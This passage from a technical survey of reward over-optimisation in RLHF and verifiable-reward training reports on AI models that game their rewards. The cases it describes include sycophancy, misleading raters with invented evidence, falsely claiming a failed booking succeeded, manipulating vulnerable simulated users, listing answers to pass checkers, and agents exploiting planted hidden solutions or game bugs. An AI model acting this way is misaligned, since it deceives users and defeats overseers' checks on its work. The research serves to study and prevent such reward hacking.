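and the best choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

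The second bound comes from the limited number of labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives only the average reward. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ labelled responses. If rewards are normally distributed, the best response's reward is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean. The same argument applies when the labels are noisy.

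Aouad and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly achievable. They pick about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, so 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 responses. When $K$ and the number of relevant comparisons are large, the resulting gain is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound.

Suppose $p = 0.01$ and the KL budget is large. The bound is then 4.17σ with 300,000 comparisons and 4.69σ with 3 million, so ten times as many labels raise it by about 12%. Doubling the 4.17σ bound would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. If the KL budget is only 5, the bound is 3.16σ with either 300,000 or 3 million comparisons.

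Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting the budget $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused, and a larger one adds only the risk of over-optimisation. For best-of-n, where $K$ is about $\log n - 1$, this means increasing $n$ in proportion to the number of labels. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, but a tenfold error changes the recommended budget by only 2.3.

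In the experiment, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$, 80.3% for one in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

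These results are strong evidence that extra labels bring quickly diminishing returns, but much weaker evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, while $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the larger proxies better. The difference matters little in practice. With ten times more labels, the further gain would be about 37% of the gain between 600 and 300,000 labels under $\log M$, and about 30% under $\sqrt{\log M}$.

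The theory doesn't explain the fall in true reward, because its bound is flat beyond $K = \log(1 + 2pM)$, whereas measured gold scores can decline. The experiment also covered only best-of-n and a reweighting of finished responses. PPO uses KL divergence much less efficiently, so the recommended budgets can't be applied to it directly, though the principle that the budget should depend on the labels may still hold.

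### When a small KL divergence hides a large error

When rewards are normally distributed, a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference policy can raise its score only slightly, whether or not the gain is real. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this limit no longer holds when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

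The policy does so by behaving like the reference policy almost all the time and very occasionally producing a response with an enormous score. Suppose it produces responses scoring above $t$ with probability $1/t$, which adds at least about one point to its average score. The table compares a normal distribution of the reference policy's scores with a heavy-tailed one, in which they exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. The last column gives the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, an alternative measure of distance.

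| Threshold $t$ | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, normal tail | KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5.0 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 50 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, rarer and more extreme hacks require less KL divergence, whereas with normally distributed errors they require more. A KL penalty therefore steers the policy towards extreme hacks in the heavy-tailed case. The policy's proxy score can then grow without limit while its true reward stays close to that of the reference policy, which Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

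"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normal, although scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The paper also searched directly for token sequences that one of the models overrated. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and an average score less than 0.03 points higher, a very small gain for that much divergence. Ordinary over-optimisation seems a more realistic concern for such models than the catastrophic kind.

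The theorem also shows only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence than to find a policy with almost no divergence. Their guarantee for light-tailed errors assumes that the errors are independent of quality, which is unlikely in practice. Limiting the range of the scores rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but a reward model with scores between 0 and 1 can still rank bad responses above good ones.

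### Stronger penalties

The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

In the earlier example with two responses, raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a KL divergence of 0.37 and a χ² divergence of 0.64. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.9 gives a KL divergence of 5.9 and a χ² divergence of 809. A χ² penalty therefore discourages making very rare responses common much more strongly than a KL penalty does.

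Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it limits the damage from any proxy that correlates with the true reward. Let $r$ be that correlation under the base policy. If a policy raises the proxy reward by $g$ standard deviations, its true reward changes by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

standard deviations. To see why, write the standardised proxy as $r$ times the standardised true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error. That error has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise its average by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of 0.43 if the χ² divergence is 2, but guarantees nothing once it exceeds 5.3. Unlike Kwa and colleagues' guarantee, this one doesn't need independent errors.

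Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment used a larger reward model as the true reward. The fine-tuned model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94. Results with the KL penalty varied by 0.27 between runs, so it is uncertain whether χ² is better than KL, but both were much better than no penalty. The researchers chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which developers can't observe. The χ² penalty worked over a wider range of coefficients, which may be more useful than its slightly higher score.

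Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the same divergence to offline training. They argue that over-optimisation happens partly because the algorithms make poor use of the labels they have. They measure coverage by averaging $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses. This average equals the χ² divergence plus one, so penalising χ² penalises poor coverage. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to combine the χ² and KL penalties. With β = 0.1 and a rejected response whose probability doesn't change, a one-point gap in implicit reward makes the preferred response about nine times as likely as it was under the reference model, compared with 22,000 times under DPO.

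Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with the best policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Pessimistic methods offer this kind of guarantee, and like them, χPO can't make up for missing data.

In tasks with many steps, the choice of divergence matters less than what it measures. RLHF penalises changes in action probabilities, but a small change in actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time kept the policy close to the base policy by this measure, yet patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward, in thousands, for the best coefficient of each penalty.

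| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on action probabilities | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on action probabilities | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 |
| True reward used for training | −43.4 |

Penalties on changes in action probabilities prevented most of the damage but gave no improvement over the base policy. Penalising changes in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there achieved most of the gain available from the true reward. The distribution of these visits has no simple formula when the environment is unknown, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the trained policy's experience from the base policy's and estimated the divergence from its output. The two kinds of penalty are identical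 for single responses to a fixed set of prompts.

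## Exploiting the mistakes of human raters

In the gold-model experiments, only the proxy could be wrong because the gold score was correct by definition, but human raters can also mislabel responses. A reward model predicts which responses raters will approve, so even a perfect one would predict their mistakes.

Let $U(x,y)$ be the true reward, and let $h(x,y)$ be the reward that unlimited labels from the same raters would reveal. The reward model's error is then a sum of two parts:

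$$r_\phi - U = (r_\phi - h) + (h - U)$$

The difference $r_\phi - h$ is the fitting error that causes much of over-optimisation, and more labels reduce it. The difference $h - U$ is the raters' own error. More labels from the same raters measure this error more precisely but do not reduce it.

| | Reward model predicts the raters' choices | Reward model mispredicts them |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters are right** | Training improves the responses | Error of fit: more labels or a better reward model help |
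| **Raters are wrong** | The policy learns what misleads raters: more labels from them don't help | Both errors: more labels remove only the error of fit |

Raters' random mistakes do little harm because they average out. Majority voting among five independent raters cuts a 30% chance of picking the worse response to 16%. But if a fault in the worse response misleads 70% of raters into picking it, voting raises the error rate to 84%. Even without voting, training with a weak KL penalty can make the model almost always produce a response that only 70% of raters prefer, as in the earlier example with three outcomes.

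Invented citations are one such fault. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to look up the references to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and preference pipelines skip this step because it is expensive.

### Labels that reward agreement

*Sycophancy* means seeking approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

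Sharma and colleagues tested whether preference labels encourage this, using 15,000 labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 describe how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, then fitted a regression that predicted the rater's choice from these descriptions. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

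They also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. The persuasive response usually lost to a correction with an explanation, but it won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

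Preferring a response that agrees with the user isn't always a mistake, since users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both how valid the user's claims were and how far each response agreed with them. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

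| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

These results weaken the explanation that raters simply like flattery. Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, and annotators in Community Alignment, who were sampled from five countries, showed hardly any preference for it. The large figure for Chatbot Arena fits that explanation better. Its voters judge answers to their own prompts, so a voter who has just defended their own bad behaviour may also choose the winning answer.

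Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels but didn't train a model on them. They note that even labels that favor agreement for good reasons could teach a model that agreement in general earns reward.

Replacing human raters with a model judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that tended to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They had a language model turn each value into a grading rubric, using a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony still rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong.

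They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on each rubric, and on an opposite rubric that played down the same value. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000. This effect is modest given that the values were chosen to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values gave gaps in both directions.

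On prompts written to elicit sycophancy, 14 models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.2% to 47.9%. Putting a short profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The models received no training between the two measurements, so preference labels are only one influence on how often a deployed model agrees inappropriately.

### Wrong answers that convince

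In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to judge the chosen answer. In a programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

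For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

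| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

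Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the rise. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because raters spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to spot.

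In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what these results show about ordinary RLHF. They report that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so these models could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The policy received a passage cut so short that 86–88% of questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the trained policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

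They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer Llama model and changed the prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model and prompts but cut the passage as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage explains most of the gain. However, the reward hacking had already disappeared in that run, so the missing text can't be the only cause of the hacking.

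Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information intentionally, because real raters often can't read everything either. But a reward model without access to the passage may have less information than the raters whose judgements it was trained on, so part of the problem may be that it fits those judgements poorly. The programming result is better evidence of rater error because its reward copied something raters actually do, although the training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

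Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The original human study still shows that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models, but it gives little indication of how large the effect would be in a well-built system.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback has created an incentive to mislead in commercial products, but they attribute this to feedback from users rather than paid raters. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT.

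OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together with changes to memory and training data, this reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

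A small change in how rewards are weighted can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the main reward puts an honest answer one point ahead of a flattering one, while user feedback puts the flattering one two points ahead. If the main reward has a weight of 70% and user feedback 30%, the honest answer leads by 0.1 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

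The update passed OpenAI's usual tests, but none of the automatic evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing that users were approving the wrong thing.

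To catch bad models, OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. For training, it had earlier promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily and to refine its methods to steer models away from sycophancy.

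OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports testing the changes separately. The incident is therefore strong evidence that user approval can hide a serious fault, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the fault.

### When the user is also the rater

A paid rater usually compares two finished responses to someone else's question, whereas a user rates a conversation that has already affected them. In MDP terms, the user's beliefs and mood are part of the state, and the policy can change them before the user gives the rating that serves as the reward.

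Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. They repeatedly collected conversations with the latest policy and trained it on them with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad ratings instead of comparisons between pairs of responses.

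| Simulated situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

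Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though it conflicted with the model's safety training. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so manipulation didn't require a long relationship with the user.

Williams and colleagues also tested the therapy setting with only some users easy to influence. The background information hinted at which users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others appropriately. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

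Mixing safety training into each round barely reduced the harm but improved the policy's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though in some cases the policy learned subtler manipulation instead.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call the setting with undecided users unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what a policy can learn from such feedback, but they don't measure how often real users give it. The results where only 2% of users reward bad behaviour matter more, because they require only that a few such users exist and that the policy can recognise them.

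### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the booking task, even a careful user could give the wrong rating, because the chat doesn't show whether the tool worked. Williams and colleagues list the user's limited view as one cause of bad feedback, citing a 2024 paper by Leon Lang and others.

Let $s$ be everything that happened and $o$ the part the rater observes. A reasonable rater estimates the true reward from what they believe about the rest:

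$$h(o) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}\left[U(s)\right]$$

where $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability that the rater gives to $s$ after observing $o$. Two rollouts that look the same to the rater get the same score, and no number of labels can separate them.

Suppose a successful booking is worth 1, a failure the user knows about is worth 0, and one they discover at the airport is worth −1. The tool works 80% of the time, but users believe 95% of success messages are true. They therefore rate a success message at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and an error message at 0.

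| Policy | Average rating | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reports failures honestly | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Always claims success | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Training on the ratings favours the policy that lies, even after users gain experience with it. If users learn that only 80% of success messages are true, they rate such a message at 0.60, which is now correct on average. But after a failed booking, the policy still gets a rating of 0.60 for claiming success, compared with 0 for admitting the failure.

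Raters can't give credit for useful work they can't see. An assistant that describes at length how it checked a travel date may get a higher rating than one that checked it silently, even if the description wastes the user's time.

### Rewards without a rater

With standard RL, the reward for the booking task could come from the airline's reservation system. A false success message would then earn nothing, because the reward wouldn't depend on what the user believes. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether a chess program has won, so it can't earn reward by convincing someone that it did.

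A person's beliefs affect the reward only if the designer makes the reward depend on them. The advertising bandit's reward does, because it is based on clicks, and people may click on a misleading headline because of what they expect to find. A program that computes the reward can still reproduce human mistakes. Wen and colleagues' program for rewarding code copied the raters' habit of trying only a few easy tests.

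Training the models on correctness instead made them more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is the most direct evidence that the source of the reward matters, because the comparison used the same tasks. It applies only where a program can check correctness, and the program itself can be faulty.

### Improving the judgements

One remedy is to give raters more information or time. Sharma and colleagues estimated how much a perfect judge would help. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 responses to each misconception and had each judge pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model picked a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a judge that always preferred the truth. Even that judge picked some sycophantic responses, probably because some sets contained no truthful one. Asking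 for truthful answers in the preference model's input also helped, but much less than the perfect judge.

The rise from near-chance accuracy to 72% in Chandna and colleagues' work also shows the value of information, though their change gave information to the policy as well as the reward model. But information can't remove a preference for flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes studies in which people rated sycophantic responses higher in quality and placed more trust in the models that gave them.

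Language models can also help raters by criticising a response, writing tests, splitting a task into smaller parts or debating each other. Wen and colleagues recommend more research on such help, but note that most studies had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Results on ordinary mistakes may be too optimistic, because a policy trained against assisted raters would be rewarded for errors that both the raters and the assistant miss.

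Another option is to ask for the rating once the outcome is known. In the booking example, a user at the airport would rate the lie at −1 and an honest error message at 0, which reverses the incentive. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating this hindsight during training, which avoids the wait but makes the reward depend on the simulator's accuracy.

The delay before collecting ratings also has to be long enough for the harm to appear. In Williams and colleagues' simulation with undecided users, those who took the harmful step had a good experience at first and then rated the chatbot more highly. These ratings already reflected an outcome, but they rewarded the harmful advice because the damage came later.

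## Exploiting checkers and environments

Flattery has no effect on a program that compares an answer with a known solution. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of rule-based check with a language-model judge in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems, using the check as the reward in one run and the judge's scores in another. The judge was the same size as the policy and had the correct answer in its input. Accuracy on new problems rose from 37.5% to 72.9% with the rule-based check but fell to 1.9% with the judge. Policies trained with the judge learned formatting tricks that earned high scores for wrong answers.

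This is a good reason to use a program where one is available. But reward hacking can still occur, because a program scores only what its author thought to check.

### Three ways a programmed reward can fail

| What goes wrong | Example | Counterpart in single-turn RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts wrong answers | Code passes the available tests but fails on other inputs | The reward model overrates a poor response |
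| The task rewards the wrong thing | A response meets a formatting rule but ignores the question | Raters approve of something the developers don't want |
| The policy's actions reach the scoring process | An agent changes the tests or finds a file with the answers | None, as long as the response is only text that a reward model reads |

The case in the middle row can occur even if the checker never makes a mistake. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a question, and a panel of model judges scored its answer 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When they also required the response to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned "No." followed by five digits. This response fully met the constraint, but its quality score was only 2.00.

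Training on such constraints makes this more common. Across five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average share of constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

A single-turn RLHF policy can't tamper with its reward in the way the last row describes. Its text may cause the reward model to give a wrong score, but the policy can't change the reward model's parameters or open the file of preference labels. In iterative RLHF, the policy influences the next reward model, but only through the responses that raters compare.

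Whether anything executes the response matters more than the number of turns. In verifiable-reward training on code, the scoring program runs what the policy wrote, so even a single response can affect the machine that scores it. Agentic RL allows many more actions and lets the policy explore the environment first.

### How an exploit takes over

Over-optimisation of a reward model is usually gradual. Responses get a little longer or more confident, and each change earns a slightly higher score. A pass-or-fail checker gives no partial credit for nearly exploiting it, so training can't reinforce an exploit until the policy happens to sample it.

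After that, the exploit can spread quickly. When a response that uses it is the only one in its group to pass, GRPO reinforces that response as strongly as it would a rare correct solution.

The policy doesn't have to move far from the reference policy either. Suppose the reference policy produces the exploit with probability 0.001. A policy that produces nothing else has a KL divergence of

$$\ln\frac{1}{0.001} \approx 6.9$$

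By comparison, the true reward in the earlier example of over-optimisation peaked at a divergence of 55. If the policy uses the exploit on only one prompt in ten, the average divergence is 0.69. With β = 0.01, the KL penalty on an exploited prompt is 0.07, while passing the check can add almost one point to the reward.

Exploits should be most common on hard problems, because the KL-regularised optimum keeps responses with equal rewards in the same proportions as under the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time and exploits the checker 0.1% of the time, about 0.5% of the accepted responses are exploits. If it solves the problem only 0.001% of the time and exploits the checker at the same rate, about 99% of the accepted responses are exploits.

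Actual training can change this proportion. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it does so for a fixed checker that accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. For correct responses, hacks and rejected responses, let $g_G$, $g_H$ and $g_N$ be the gradients of the logarithm of each group's total probability. Let $u = g_H - g_G$ be the direction that favours hacks over correct responses, and $v = g_G - g_N$ the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones. In the limit of very small training steps, $q$ grows exactly when

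$$u^\top v + q\,\|u\|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if updates that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. The second term comes from the hacks themselves, which contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses.

In the simplest case, there is one response of each kind, each with its own adjustable score. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so the hacks' share of accepted responses grows only if it is already more than half. In a language model, different responses share parameters, so a smaller share can be enough. In one of Moya and colleagues' bandit experiments with shared parameters, correctness improved throughout when the starting share was 10%. With a share of 30%, it rose at first and then fell, and with 50%, it fell from the start.

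They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the right two digits but was wrong before them, so copying the hint passed the check. The model had first been fine-tuned on equal numbers of correct responses and hacks, along with some rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its responses on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This shows that an exploit can displace nearly all correct responses, but not how often that happens in practice, because the experiment made the exploit unusually easy to find.

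### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies a less artificial exploit. In its tasks, a model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must give a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A checker that tests only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly will also accept a list of the eastbound trains by name.

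To distinguish a real rule from a list of names, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car and tested the same answer again. A real rule still works because red cars are still red, but a list of the old names fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails after the renaming.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest quarter of tasks solved with a real rule |
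|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and others without verifiable-reward training | 0 | up to 14% |

Over 90% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the tasks, as expected from the calculation above. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts, but also many more real rules.

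Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, but the table supports a weaker claim. Nearly three quarters of the shortcuts come from GPT-5 nano, OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models in the table, and Olmo 3 had verifiable-reward training but took no shortcuts. Comparing the two Olmo models is more informative because they differ mainly in how long RL lasted, and shortcuts appeared only after the longer run.

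The best evidence about the cause comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model twice with the same RL recipe for about 500 steps, once with the original checker and once with the checker that renames the trains. In the run with the original checker, scores from the two checkers rose together until about step 250, then separated sharply. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, on a scale where the maximum reward was 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. We would expect this sudden separation if the policy discovered an exploit partway through training.

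### Which checker errors do harm

Checkers make many kinds of error, and some hardly matter. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds using a task built so that a program could compute the exact true reward of every response.

A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an agent's request, based on ten features such as the tool and the user's role. The policy has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 combinations of values, so a program can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision. The true reward is high if the explanation names the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

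Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each of several imperfect checkers. Before training, they measured how often each checker gave the worse of two explanations the higher score, counting ties as half. The model's true reward was 0.731 at the start.

| What the checker rewards | How often it ranks the worse explanation higher | True reward after training |
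|---|---|---|
| The exact true reward (two runs) | 0% | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The true reward, misreading 5% of features at random | 4% | 0.821 |
| The true reward, misreading 15% of features at random (two runs) | 14% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Naming the features that matter, with no penalty for extras | 13% | 0.692 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision (two runs) | 21% | 0.667 and 0.639 |
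| Stating the right decision | 50% | 0.714 |

Training with the two checkers that ignore extra features led the model to name almost every feature. In one late example, it named eight features when only three mattered. Both checkers would give that explanation a full score, but its true score is about 0.55 because it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/8. In the first run that rewarded naming enough features, the checker's score on new tasks reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667.

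The checker that scored only the decision ranked explanations no better than chance, but the loss was smaller. The model almost always stated the right decision, so every response in a group usually got the same reward, which left no training signal in 137 of the 150 steps.

Training with a language-model judge also caused no measurable harm. The judge ranked the worse explanation higher in 9% of comparisons and tended to score explanations slightly too low, and the model trained with it reached 0.865. This was a single run, but together with Ackermann and colleagues' results, it suggests that a judge's ranking accuracy matters more than whether the judge is a program or a language model.

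For a given rate of ranking errors, checkers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. Overrating can reward a bad habit that the policy can learn, whereas underrating mostly wastes good examples. Overrating was again worse in a second implementation, but the size of the damage did not replicate. Rewarding "enough features" instead of using exact rewards lowered scores by 0.218 points in the original experiment and by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later runs.

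Arunkumar and colleagues therefore advise making a checker too strict rather than too lenient. But they also cite work on school mathematics in which randomly rejecting correct answers did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. This is compatible with their advice because a policy can learn to exploit a consistent error but not a random one.

### Agents and planted exploits

Counting how often agents exploit an environment is hard because someone has to decide which unusual actions were illegitimate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting the exploits. Language models were given text games such as Wordle and Battleship, along with a simulated file system containing temptations such as a hidden solution, game code with a bug, or a file with the opponent's instructions. A program recorded whether the model used any of these.

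Across 12 models and 21 games, models used a planted exploit in 17.2% of runs of three games each. Individual models' averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models exploited bugs in the game code most often, at 34.8%, while 3.8% of runs included an attempt to edit what the opponent would read. A model's rate for one kind of exploit poorly predicted its rate for another.

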